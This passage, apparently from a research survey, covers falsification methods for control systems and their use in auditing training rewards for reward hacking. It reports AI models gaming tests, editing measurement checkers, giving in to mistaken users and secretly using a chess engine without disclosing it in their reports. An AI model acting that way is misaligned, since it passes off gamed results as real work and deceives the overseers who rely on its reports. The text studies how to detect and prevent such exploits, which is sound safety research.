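
The solver is the weak point because robustness is calculated using minimums and maximums, and encoding these requires variables that can only be 0 or 1. The solver's computation can grow exponentially with the number of these variables, and the simulation count doesn't include it. *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights* (Bak, Hekal and colleagues, 2025) removes these variables by using a weighted version of robustness. It also adds weights to compensate for errors in the linear model.

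Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a neural network or a decision tree as the surrogate. The network takes considerable computing power to build, and the tree takes less. Either can produce a spurious counterexample, which violates the requirement in the surrogate but not in the real simulator. If a simulation shows that a counterexample from the network is spurious, the tool excludes it and searches again. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, learn the equations of motion with a neural network, incorporating any structure engineers already know. Their method needs orders of magnitude fewer experiments than optimizers that do not model the dynamics.

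A surrogate can also be too crude. ARIsTEO's predicts each output from two earlier outputs and two earlier inputs, and ARIsTEO never falsified AT1.

### Tree search over the formula

ForeSee, built for requirements that mix signals of different scales, treats the formula as a tree whose branches are its sub-formulas, and it must decide which branch to attack. Each attack is a short run of CMA-ES. To choose among branches, ForeSee uses a rule called UCB1, which in its usual form picks the branch with the highest value of

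$$\bar{r}_j + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_j}}.$$

Here $\bar{r}_j$ is the average success of branch $j$ so far, $n_j$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N$ is the total number of tries, and ForeSee sets $c$ to 0.2. If one branch has averaged 0.5 over 16 tries and another 0.4 over 4 tries, their values are about 0.62 and 0.64. The search therefore picks the second branch, despite its lower average, because it has been tried less.

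This can help only if the formula has several parts to choose between. AT1 has a single atom, so the result there depends on CMA-ES. On AT6b, which combines vehicle speed and engine speed, ForeSee needed 171.5 simulations, compared with 251.3 for random sampling. ForeSee's developers ran it again for the next year's contest, described in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026). This time it needed 252.4 simulations, and the advantage had disappeared.

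### A language model that proposes inputs

None of these methods uses the knowledge that a throttle makes a car go faster. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built LLM-Falsifier to use such knowledge. A program reads the names and ranges of the inputs from the model files and puts them into a prompt with the STL formula. The language model replies with one input, the simulator runs it, and the program adds the result to the prompt. The prompt keeps the ten most recent attempts, each with its robustness, some values of the output signals and the critical time, which is the moment that determined the robustness. In AT1, if the car's speed peaks at 119.6 after 20 seconds, the critical time is 20 seconds.

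The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and stopped each run after 100 simulations to save money. LLM-Falsifier came first or tied for first on 14 of 21 requirements, ranked by the number of successful runs and then by the mean number of simulations. On six of them, it found a violation with its first input in every run. The table combines its results with those of the 2025 competition. Each figure is the mean number of simulations, with the number of successful runs in brackets if it was below ten.

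| Requirement | Random | Annealing (ATheNA) | Bayesian (ConBO-LS) | Tree search (ForeSee) | Linear surrogate (FReaK) | LLM, up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed at most 120 for 20 s | none (0) | none (0) | none (0) | 406.2 (5) | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| AT6b: speed below 50 for 8 s, if engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s | 251.3 | 191.8 (9) | 544.6 (9) | 171.5 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| AT51: after a shift into first gear, stay there for 2.5 s | 923.0 (1) | 340.2 (4) | none (0) | 15.0 | 8.7 | none (0) |
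| NN: a levitated magnet settles near its target position | 38.6 | 321.9 | 366.9 | 115.1 | 2.0 | 97.0 (1) |
| CC5: spacing in a line of five cars | 28.5 | 75.1 | 42.3 | 68.6 | 48.2 | 17.1 |

FReaK is the most dependable method here, because it found a violation in every run on all 21 requirements that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compare. But it sometimes needs more simulations. On another requirement for the five cars, it needed 176.7 with signals it chose itself and 1,349.9 with step signals.

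The ranking of the other methods changes from row to row. Random sampling never falsifies AT1 but always falsifies NN, while the LLM falsifies AT1 immediately and NN in only one of ten runs. Random sampling needs an average of 38.6 simulations on NN, so it would succeed within 100 about 93% of the time, and the LLM's smaller budget therefore does not explain its result there. How hard a requirement is to falsify depends on the search method, so a failed search with one method is weak evidence about what another would find.

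On AT51, random sampling found one violation in more than 14,000 simulations, while the LLM found none in ten runs totaling 1,000 simulations. With the LLM's budget, random sampling would also have failed in all ten runs about 93% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that random sampling works better than the LLM.

Much of the difficulty of AT51 came from the shape of the inputs. LLM-Falsifier, ConBO-LS and Part-X used the same smooth signals with widely spaced control points, and all three failed in every run. Random sampling with step signals succeeded in all ten runs, with an average of 20.5 simulations. A step in the throttle can presumably force two quick gear changes, which a smooth curve rarely does. ForeSee used steps in both versions of the contest, which probably explains its good result.

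### When knowledge of the signals helps

To find out which information mattered, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, four versions of the prompt. The first listed the inputs only by number and reported only the robustness, and each later version added more information.

| Prompt | AT1 | AT6b | CC5 | NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 25.2 (9) | 60.2 (5) | 12.0 | none (0) |
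| Plus formula and signal names | 1.4 | 50.7 (9) | 59.0 (5) | none (0) |
| Plus output values | 1.4 | 14.2 | 49.5 (4) | none (0) |
| Plus critical time | 1.2 | 9.3 | 29.0 (7) | none (0) |

On AT1, nearly all the difference came from the names. The researchers could read the reasoning of one open model, gpt-oss-20b, which concluded that it needed high throttle and low brake. Full throttle does not work on AT6b, because it takes the engine above 3,000 rpm, where the speed limit no longer applies. The car has to accelerate briskly without exceeding that engine speed, and the model cannot tell from the names how much throttle that takes. On AT6b the output values helped most, probably because they showed the model how far off it was.

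On CC5, GPT-5-nano did worse when it was given names. It succeeded in every run with numbers alone, but with names it succeeded in only half and took longer. The inputs are the throttle and brake of the first car only, while the requirement also concerns the gap between the last two, so common sense about driving may have misled the model. With 21 requirements and ten runs each, one such reversal could be chance. But a second LLM tool, GLLMPro, also did poorly on CC5 in the 2026 competition. It used GPT-5, step inputs and the full budget of 1,500 simulations. Khandait and colleagues report that it falsified CC5 in seven of ten runs, with an average of 250.9 simulations, while random sampling succeeded in all ten with an average of 37.4.

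Misleading names can't explain the failure on NN, since GPT-5-nano also failed there without them. Its guesses may have been less varied than random ones, though nobody has tested this. On NNx, another requirement for the magnet, the numbers-only prompt also led to a violation with the first input in all ten runs, so not every first-try success depends on names.

Human hints have the same problem. The ATheNA team reverse-engineered each model and wrote a score to steer the annealing towards likely violations. For AT1, the score correctly rewarded high throttle and low brake, but ATheNA still failed in every run. The LLM could go straight to full throttle, whereas annealing had to get there in small random steps. For NN, the hint was to make the target position low at 20 seconds, and it had the same weight in both versions of the problem. With step inputs, ATheNA needed 58.0 simulations and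 random sampling needed 277.2. In the free version, ATheNA needed 321.9 and random sampling needed 38.6.

Better models fail less often. On a requirement that all five cars keep their distance, GPT-5-nano succeeded in one of ten runs, while GPT-5-mini succeeded in all ten, with an average of 9.0 simulations.

A low simulation count does not always save time. GPT-5-mini took 81.8 seconds per attempt on the transmission benchmark, so its 4.7 attempts on AT6b took about six and a half minutes. Random sampling would finish its 251.3 simulations sooner if each took less than about 1.5 seconds. Many reward functions, such as a program that compares a number with an answer key, run in milliseconds, so thousands of random trials can take less time than one GPT-5-mini attempt.

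## What counts as an exploit when the thing under test is a reward

When engineers falsify a car's control software, they search over inputs such as the throttle, and the requirement concerns what the car does. To test a reward function before training, they have to search over the agent's actions directly, because no trained policy exists yet. The simulator turns the actions into a trajectory, and the reward function scores it. An exploit is a trajectory that gets a high score but fails the intended objective. The requirement has to mention both the score and the objective, because doing the job well should also earn a high score.

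### The audit formula

Let $R$ be the total reward of a run, $c$ a threshold and $\psi$ (psi) a formula that states the intended objective. The requirement is that if $R$ is at least $c$, then $\psi$ holds:

$$(R \geq c) \rightarrow \psi$$

"If A then B" is logically the same as "not A, or B". The robustness of $R \geq c$ is $R - c$, "not" reverses its sign, and "or" takes the larger margin. The robustness of the whole requirement is therefore

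$$\rho = \max\big(c - R,\ \rho(\psi)\big).$$

Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, give the same rule for implications in general. The larger of two numbers is negative only if both are, so a negative score means the run earned more than $c$ and violated $\psi$. Such a run is an exploit, and a falsifier can look for one by minimising the score.

Falsification tools already handle requirements of this form. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) states that in most requirements used in industrial practice, some trigger must always lead to a response. Here the trigger is a high reward, and the response is that the agent has done the job.

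For a verifier that returns 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, $c$ should lie between the two, for example at 0.5. With $c = 1$, an accepted answer would give $c - R = 0$, so the score could never be negative. With $c = 0.5$, the score is negative exactly when the verifier accepts an answer that violates $\psi$, which Ray calls a "silent false positive".

### A robot that earns more by dawdling

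Consider a robot on a track with positions 0 to 10. It starts at 0 and has up to 40 steps, in each of which it can move forward by one, move back by one or stay where it is. It gets 5 points for each forward step, as a reward for progress, and loses none for moving back. Reaching position 10 earns another 10 points and ends the run. Going straight there earns 60 points, so we set $c = 61$ to test whether a run can outscore the direct route without reaching position 10.

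Suppose $\psi$ is "eventually reaches position 10". Its robustness is the furthest position reached minus 10, so a robot that never moves scores −10 and one that arrives scores 0, which counts as success here. A stricter $\psi$ is "reaches position 10 within 12 steps", whose robustness depends only on the furthest position reached in the first 12 steps.

| Run | Reward | 61 − reward | Score with "eventually" | Score with "within 12 steps" |
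|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Go straight to 10 | 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shuttle between 0 and 1 | 100 | −39 | −9 | −9 |
| Go to 9, then shuttle between 8 and 9 | 120 | −59 | −1 | −1 |
| The same, but move to 10 on step 40 | 135 | −74 | 0 | −1 |
| Shuttle between 0 and 1 for 30 steps, then go straight to 10 | 135 | −74 | 0 | −9 |

A run that never arrives can earn at most 120. The maximum for any run is 135, which takes 25 forward steps and 15 backward ones.

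If a tester maximised the reward, a perfect optimizer would return one of the 135-point runs. The tester would check it against "eventually reaches position 10", see that the robot arrives, and might conclude that the reward function works. Minimising the audit score would instead lead to the run in which the robot shuttles between 0 and 1, earning 100 points without reaching position 10. Maximising reward exposes an exploit only if the search happens to return a run that fails the job. If doing the job earns slightly more reward than a trick, the search may use its whole budget on runs that do the job.

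The audit score ranks the 100-point shuttle as a worse violation than the 120-point one because the robot stays further from its goal, but training favours higher reward. A tester who wants to know which exploits training might reinforce could use the audit score to find exploits and then rank them by reward. These totals are undiscounted. Discounting would give the two 135-point runs different totals, because the robot collects its points earlier in one of them.

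The result also depends on the threshold. With $c = 41$, a robot that goes to 9 and stops would earn 45 points, and its run would count as an exploit even though it merely fell short. With $c = 121$, no run would violate the "eventually" requirement. Setting the threshold just above the reward for the best honest run avoids both problems, but the designer must know roughly what that reward is.

The formula can also give an optimizer poor guidance. Suppose a search starts from the direct route, which scores 1. Adding one step back and one step forward raises the reward to 65 and lowers the "eventually" score to 0. Every longer detour that ends at 10 also scores 0, so the score doesn't guide the search toward runs that don't arrive. The reward and $\psi$ may also have very different scales, which causes the same problem as mixing vehicle speed with engine speed. Zhang and colleagues avoid this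 by working on one of the two conditions at a time, and changing the units made almost no difference to their results.

Neither problem matters much for this robot. Forty random moves include about 13 forward steps, worth about 67 points, and usually leave the robot short of position 10, so even random sampling would soon find an exploit.

The last column of the table also shows that the score measures distance and ignores lateness. Both 135-point runs arrive on step 40, but they score −1 and −9 because the robot was at different distances from the goal during the first 12 steps. Zhang and colleagues note that other versions of robustness measure time, such as how long before a deadline an event occurs.

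### The oracle problem

Whether the 135-point runs are exploits depends on what the designer wanted. We can't use the reward function to decide, because it is what we are testing. The runs are slow but acceptable if the robot only has to arrive before the run ends. If it should arrive promptly, they are exploits, and a search that uses "eventually reaches position 10" as its requirement will miss them.

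Software testers call this the oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to a 1978 work by William Howden and argue that researchers have made much more progress on generating test inputs automatically than on checking the outputs.

A search misses exploits when its oracle accepts behaviour the designer would reject, and raises false alarms when the oracle rejects behaviour the designer would accept. Barr and colleagues compare real oracles with an imaginary one that is always right, and note that a real oracle cannot, in general, avoid both kinds of error. A real oracle may also be partial, giving no verdict on some behaviour.

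Formal definitions of reward hacking assume an imaginary oracle, a true reward function that measures what the designer wants. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that if policies may choose their actions at random, this condition holds only in trivial cases, such as when one of the two reward functions is constant.

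*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a useful definition needs a threshold for the true reward, below which hacking has occurred. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the resulting definition. It applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and it counts such a proxy as hackable if

$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

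Here $J_r$ is the expected true reward, and $\pi^*_{\tilde r}$ is the policy that maximises the proxy reward $\tilde r$. The condition holds when fully optimising the proxy yields less expected true reward than following the reference policy.

The robot's proxy can be hackable under one of these definitions but not another. Suppose the true reward is 1 for arriving at any time and 0 otherwise. Switching from the direct route to the 100-point shuttle raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so the proxy is hackable according to Skalse and colleagues. But the policy that earns the most from the proxy arrives on step 40, so its true reward is at least as high as any reference policy's, and the proxy is not hackable under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*.

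A policy whose training stalled at the shuttle would still fail to do the job. The audit formula detects this failure because it applies to individual runs and does not depend on training reaching any particular policy.

### Oracles in use

A temporal-logic requirement gives a margin as well as a verdict, and a computer can evaluate it quickly. But it needs measurable signals, such as position or speed, and somebody has to choose details like the 12-step limit. Text and code rarely provide such signals, so researchers who test verifiers use other oracles.

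Ray passes each generated answer to the verifier under test and to a stricter one, and counts a candidate exploit when the first accepts the answer and the stricter one rejects it. Ray describes the strict verifier as only an "operational proxy" for correctness. A strict verifier may reject an answer simply because it cannot parse it, so a correct answer in an unusual format can look like an exploit. Ray gave an existing validator 80 faulty tool calls, the structured commands that a language model sends to other software. The validator accepted none of them, but it had also failed to parse any of them. A strict mathematics checker could parse 76 of 100 test answers, compared with 90 for a looser one.

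For programming tasks, the oracle can be a reference solution. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) ran patches and reference fixes on the same inputs and compared the results. The comparison is repeatable, but a difference is not always an error. Of 169 patches that behaved differently from the reference on a case the task described, a language model judged 91 harmless, for example because they only changed the order of the output. Fifteen of the 91 followed the written task more closely than the reference did.

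A language model can also judge work for which no reference exists, but its verdicts are less reliable. Rajan asked a model whether newly written tests would accept the reference fix and reject a known wrong patch, and then ran the tests. Running them could check 61 of the model's "yes" verdicts, and 30 of those were wrong.

People often make the final decision, though they are slow. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, language models read every trial, and the researchers checked each reported exploit by hand. They counted an attempt only if the agent carried it out and its commands showed the purpose, as when an agent edited the program that collected the measurements. This rule still left eleven borderline cases, which they listed separately and did not count. In some of these, an agent had run measurements during development through an edited copy of a checker.

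None of these oracles can settle cases where the designer's intent is unclear. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) argues that ambiguous tasks, combined with environments full of tools and files, make it hard to say what counts as a hack. A small experiment by Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, shows how much the wording can matter. OpenAI's model Astra was told that the task would evaluate "your ability to play chess", and only a win scored a point. The model could reach a chess engine on the same computer, and it used the engine in all 20 games without ever disclosing this in its final report.

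Hoang then defined "your own ability" in the instructions as the capacity to do the task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. Astra played five new games without using the engine and lost them all. When the instructions left out the definition but said "your own reasoning" instead of "your ability", it used the engine in one game out of ten. A win still scored 1 in every version, so the instructions changed the behaviour without changing the reward.

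Hoang concludes that evaluators should distinguish a model that misunderstands an unstated rule from one that knowingly breaks a rule. In a comment on the post, Brendan Long objects that users need to know in advance that a model will do what they intend, and cannot try every phrasing. Whether the model understood the rule matters less when testing the reward function. If the designer wanted unaided chess, the scoring rule is faulty because it rewards wins with the engine.

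The chess and robot examples need different fixes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed reward signals from environments with too few constraints, but notes that the two overlap. The robot's reward is flawed, and subtracting 5 points for each backward step would remove the gain from shuttling. The chess environment has too few constraints, and removing the engine would fix that.

### Why not train on the intended objective?

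An obvious objection is that anyone who can write $\psi$ should use it as the reward. Researchers have been doing this for at least a decade. Li, Vasile and Belta, who cited reward hacking as a motivation, trained a robot to put a piece of bread into a toaster. The requirement was to avoid the table and the toaster, keep the gripper closed until it reached the slot, and then keep it open. They used the robustness of this requirement as the reward, and the trained robot succeeded in all ten trials. With a reward they had written and tuned by hand, the robot never learned when to open the gripper.

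Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, built a controller that learns to predict a system's behaviour and chooses the actions with the highest predicted robustness. In a standard task where a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the controller met the usual success criterion, although its only requirement was to reach the top. Singh and Saha, in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, also generate rewards from formal requirements during training.

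The objection is therefore right when $\psi$ is complete, easy to evaluate and easy to learn from. In many tasks, $\psi$ lacks at least one of these properties.

A requirement can expose an exploit even if it is too incomplete to train on. In the boat race, "crosses the finish line" would identify circling in the lagoon as a failure, but it doesn't specify how to race well and would give an untrained agent no feedback until its first finish. Li, Vasile and Belta saw this lack of feedback with a simulated arm that had to visit three goals in order. A reward given only for the correct sequence, with penalties for mistakes, provided too little feedback for the arm to learn a useful policy.

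A check that is impractical to run on every answer can still be used in training on a sample of them, which weakens the case for leaving it out. Moya and colleagues show that sampling can give an unbiased estimate of how a change to the policy would affect its rate of exploits. Every accepted answer must have some chance of being audited, and each exploit found is weighted by the inverse of that chance. If the chances are small, the estimate becomes noisy.

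Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied how to allocate a limited number of checks during GRPO training. GRPO gives a passing answer the largest advantage when it is the only one in its group, so they checked the groups with the fewest passing answers first and gave each exploit they caught a penalty that reversed its effect on training. In models that were already cheating in about a quarter of their answers, this brought cheating close to zero, while random checks with the same penalty and budget rule did not. On an arithmetic task, the method used 28% as many expensive checks as a full audit and came within about two percentage points of the full audit's accuracy on new problems. An expensive $\psi$ can therefore still be used sparingly in training, unless its cost is prohibitive.

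A requirement may also depend on history. A robot at position 9 can still meet the 12-step limit if it has taken 11 steps, but not if it has taken 13. A policy that receives only the position cannot distinguish these situations. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, explain that rewards of this kind break the assumption of most reinforcement learning methods that the current state contains everything relevant. Their remedy is a reward machine, an automaton that tracks which parts of the requirement are outstanding and how much time has passed.

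The experiments covered five simulated control tasks. One requirement was to visit two target regions in order, avoid unsafe regions and return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. Policies trained with the reward machine met the requirement in all or nearly all runs. Policies that were rewarded with robustness and could see past observations did much worse once the 30-step limit applied. The reward machine needs memory for each outstanding deadline, so requirements with many overlapping deadlines can exceed its capacity.

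Bozkurt and colleagues also warn against maximising average robustness. Suppose one policy scores 10 in half its runs and −1 in the rest, while another scores 1 every time. The first has the higher average, 4.5 versus 1, but violates the requirement in half its runs. A falsifier avoids these difficulties because it evaluates $\psi$ on one finished run at a time.

Even when training on $\psi$ is practical, an independent test is still needed, because any gap between $\psi$ and the designer's intent becomes a possible exploit once $\psi$ is the reward. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports such exploits in training with a formal verifier, a program that proves whether code meets its specification. In one task, about the remaining area of a farm, the specification included a helper function that already computed the answer. The model's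 code met the specification, so the verifier was correct to pass it, but the code didn't solve the intended problem.

A robot trained only on the robustness of "eventually reaches position 10" would earn no more reward for getting there sooner. A designer who trains on $\psi$ still needs another oracle to check whether $\psi$ was right.

### From control systems to rewards

No published study appears to have used S-TaLiRo or Breach to test a training reward. In *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020) used temporal-logic falsification to find disturbances that make a policy unsafe, so that the policy could learn to withstand them, but they did not test the reward.

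The closest precedent is *MOVEMO*, by Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues. They built a reward function for a simulated racing car out of six small automata. Before training, they checked it with UPPAAL, a tool that examines every state of a simplified model. One requirement was that if the car is more than 10 km/h below its target speed on a straight road, its speed reward must be negative. Equivalently, if the speed reward is zero or more, the car must not be that slow on a straight road. This is the audit formula with $c = 0$, applied at every moment. The checks helped them find and fix mistakes in the reward.

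Checking each moment separately can still miss exploits that build up over a run. The robot's reward meets the requirement that a step earns nothing unless it moves the robot forward, but the robot can earn 100 points by shuttling back and forth. A test has to add up the reward over the whole run to detect this.

Existing tools seem to allow this. Corso and colleagues note that Breach can test arbitrary Matlab functions, so a user could put the simulator and the reward function into one function and treat the running total of the reward as another signal. But researchers have so far applied the idea to rewards under other names. Ray calls it fuzzing, a software-testing term for running a program on many generated inputs, and Rajan calls it auditing a training environment. Both look for outputs that the reward accepts and a separate oracle rejects, which is the audit formula with a yes-or-no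 answer on each side. An optimizer then has no gradual score to follow, so Ray generates candidates by altering answers in prescribed ways, and Rajan asks a language model to write them.

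## Reinforcement learning as the search method

Most of the search methods described so far choose a complete input, run the simulator and get one score back. Reinforcement learning can instead train an adversary, a policy that observes the simulated system at each step and picks the next part of the input, such as a throttle setting or a gust of wind. The adversary earns more reward the closer the system comes to violating the requirement.

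If the simulator has no randomness and always starts in the same state, a fixed input can produce any trajectory this adversary can, because a tester could record the adversary's choices and replay them. The adversary may still find a given trajectory sooner, since it receives feedback at every step. If the simulator or its starting state is random, the adversary can also respond to events that a fixed input could not anticipate.

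When the search tests a reward function, the adversary acts in the agent's place. The search then becomes a kind of training run, so it is unclear how much it saves compared with training the agent itself.

### Early learned adversaries

One early attempt came from Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used the simulated car with automatic transmission, and their adversary set the throttle and brake every 1, 5 or 10 seconds. Its reward at each step was

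$$e^{-\rho} - 1,$$

where $\rho$ is the requirement's margin at that moment. With a speed limit of 120, a speed of 119 earns −0.63, 120 earns 0 and 121 earns 1.72. Because the exponential rises so steeply, the total over a run depends mostly on the worst moments, much as robustness does. Far from the limit the reward is almost flat, and a parked car and one travelling at 110 both earn about −1.

Akazaki and colleagues compared two learning algorithms, A3C and DDQN, with simulated annealing and the cross-entropy method on nine requirements. Each method had 20 attempts per requirement and up to 200 simulations per attempt. On a plain speed limit, DDQN succeeded every time, with a median of 63 simulations, while annealing and cross-entropy never succeeded. On a requirement about gear changes, cross-entropy succeeded in 85% of attempts and DDQN in 10%. They suggest that learning helps less when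 the signals are discrete, as gears are, and that DDQN tended to choose extreme inputs, which did not violate this requirement.

Each method's figures are for the time step that worked best for it, so a user who had to guess the time step would probably do worse. The surrogate tool FReaK has since taken about five simulations to falsify a similar speed requirement, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

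### Looking for the likeliest failure

Some failures are easy to find and not worth finding. Almost any car will crash if an oncoming driver swerves into its lane at the last moment, and an engineer learns little from that. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore searched for the most probable failure:

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that the run ends in a failure.}$$

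At each step $t$, the adversary earns $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$, where $x_t$ is the disturbance, such as a pilot's turn, and $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is its probability in state $s_t$. The reward uses logarithms because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. At the end, the adversary gets a bonus if the tested system failed, or a penalty equal to the distance by which it missed a failure. Suppose one crash needs three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, and another needs a single disturbance with a probability of 0.01. Their totals are −6.9 and −4.6, so, other things being equal, the adversary is rewarded more for the second.

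They tested prototypes of ACAS X, the planned replacement for TCAS, the existing system for preventing mid-air collisions. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state they could not read, so their adversary chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. These seeds determine every random event and let a tester replay a run exactly. In 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulations each, the search found 18 near-collisions, while plain random sampling with the same computing time found none. In 100 encounters between three aircraft, the search found 25 near-collisions. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and flew at the same climb rate, a rare problem that the developers already knew about.

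A variant of the method runs two systems on the same seeds and rewards the adversary when one fails and the other does not. A search of 2,700 encounters found 10 in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. A second search of the same size found 22 with the roles reversed. Ray's comparison of a verifier with a stricter one has a similar structure.

The likelihood term would also be useful for testing rewards. If $p$ is the probability that the starting policy writes each successive word, the same objective finds the accepted wrong answer that the policy is most likely to produce. In a run of five million answers, an exploit with a probability of one in a thousand should appear about 5,000 times, while one with a probability of one in a trillion will almost certainly not appear unless training first makes it more likely. However, the most likely single answer may not belong to the most likely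 kind of exploit. Ten thousand wordings of the same trick, each with a probability of one in ten million, are together as likely as a single answer with a probability of one in a thousand.

### Training on the counterexamples

Counterexamples can also be used for training. In a 2020 study, Wang and colleagues first trained a simulated car to follow another vehicle in ordinary traffic. Then, every ten training iterations, they used S-TaLiRo to search for ten behaviors of the vehicle ahead that would make the car crash or reverse, and continued training on those. They compared this method with training without an adversary and with training against an adversary trained by reinforcement learning to lower the car's reward.

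On 28,037 test scenarios based on recorded highway traffic, the braking assistant collided in 4.59% of cases when trained without an adversary, 2.70% when trained with the learned adversary and 0.015% when trained with the falsifier. For adaptive cruise control, the rates were 0.24%, 0.17% and zero. Training with the falsifier, which planned each manoeuvre in advance, led to fewer collisions than training with the learned adversary, which could react.

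Wang and colleagues explain that the learned adversary looked for low reward, which isn't always the same as danger. That explanation fits the cruise control, which also lost reward for driving too slowly. But the braking assistant lost reward only when it crashed or reversed, so low reward and danger were the same. A more likely explanation there is that the learned adversary got no signal until something went wrong, while the falsifier used robustness, which measured how close each run had come to failure.

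To fix an exploit in a reward function, the developer has to change the reward, because training the policy on the exploit with the same reward would only reinforce it.

### Adversarial Reward Auditing

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, apply a learned adversary to a reward model fitted to human preferences. The reward model stays fixed while two other networks train against it. The Hacker is a language model that learns to write high-scoring answers. The Auditor is a classifier that takes the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuinely good. In outline, the Hacker maximises

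$$R + \lambda \log A - \beta D,$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $D$ measures how far the Hacker has drifted from the starting model. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an answer that the Auditor rates at 0.9 loses 0.05 points and one that it rates at 0.1 loses 1.15, so the Hacker learns to avoid detection.

Unlike the audit formula, this objective doesn't require the answer to be bad. An excellent answer also scores well and looks genuine. Beigi and colleagues therefore filter the Hacker's answers before using them as examples of exploits. For each prompt they have an answer that people preferred and one that people rejected. They compute

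$$S = (1 - C)\,G,$$

where $G$ is the amount by which the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. $C$ measures whether the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in the same direction, within the reward model's activations, as the preferred answer does. If the rejected, preferred and Hacker answers score 1, 2 and 4, then $G = 2$. With $C = 0.9$ the result is 0.2, and with $C = 0.1$ it is 1.8, which marks the answer as a probable exploit. The filter acts as a cheap oracle, but it can miss exploits that resemble good answers in this respect.

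In the second stage, a new policy trains on the reward $R \times A^{\gamma}$, where $A$ is the Auditor's rating. These ratings averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits, although the reward model scored both groups almost equally. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer rated 0.89 would keep 79% of its reward, and one rated 0.21 would keep 4%.

The experiments covered three kinds of exploit: agreeing with a user who is wrong, padding answers, and gaming visible tests in programming tasks. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, one of three models:

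| Measure | Before RL | Ordinary RL | RL after retraining the reward model on Hacker answers | RL with the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to a mistaken user | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Answer length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Games the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Solves the programming task on hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

Retraining the reward model on the exploits the Hacker found cut test gaming from 56.9% to 32.3%, even without the Auditor. This is indirect evidence that the Hacker finds some of the same exploits as ordinary training, though the paper does not compare the two sets. With the Auditor, the policy still gamed tests almost five times as often as it did before reinforcement learning.

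Exploits also spread between tasks. A Hacker that trained only on programming gave in to mistaken users 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2%. Detection transferred less well. An Auditor did only slightly better than chance when it trained on programming and judged one of the other tasks, or trained on one of those and judged programming. The method also needs access to a reward model's activations, so it can't be applied directly to a test suite or an answer checker, which have none.

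### Learning from weaker agents

An agent that rarely fails gives an adversary few failures to learn from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) addressed this by learning from the failures of weaker agents. After about 300,000 training runs, their simulated humanoid fell only once in 110,000 attempts to stand. Earlier versions had fallen much more often, and the researchers used those falls, already recorded during training, to train a network to predict which starting poses would lead to a fall.

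The search drew many poses and simulated only the one with the highest predicted risk. In the median case, it found a fall after 33 runs, while random testing needed about 3,100 times as many. For a simulated racing car, random testing needed about 200 times as many runs as the search. Including the time to train the predictor, the searches were 61 and 27 times faster than random testing.

The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. A simpler approach replayed the exact poses that had caused falls during training. It found no failures for one of the humanoid agents because that agent had learned to handle those poses.

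The assumption is more doubtful for reward exploits. A weak robot falls more often than a strong one, but a weak language model may exploit a verifier less often, because many exploits take skill. If a small model never learns to edit a test file, that is poor evidence that a larger one won't. The exploits a small model finds are more informative, since a larger model can probably carry them out too.

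### Inventing trajectories for people to judge

A learned reward may be wrong about situations that no agent has encountered yet. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, looked for such errors by inventing trajectories. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a model of the environment from random behaviour, and then looks for the imaginary trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

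$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau).$$

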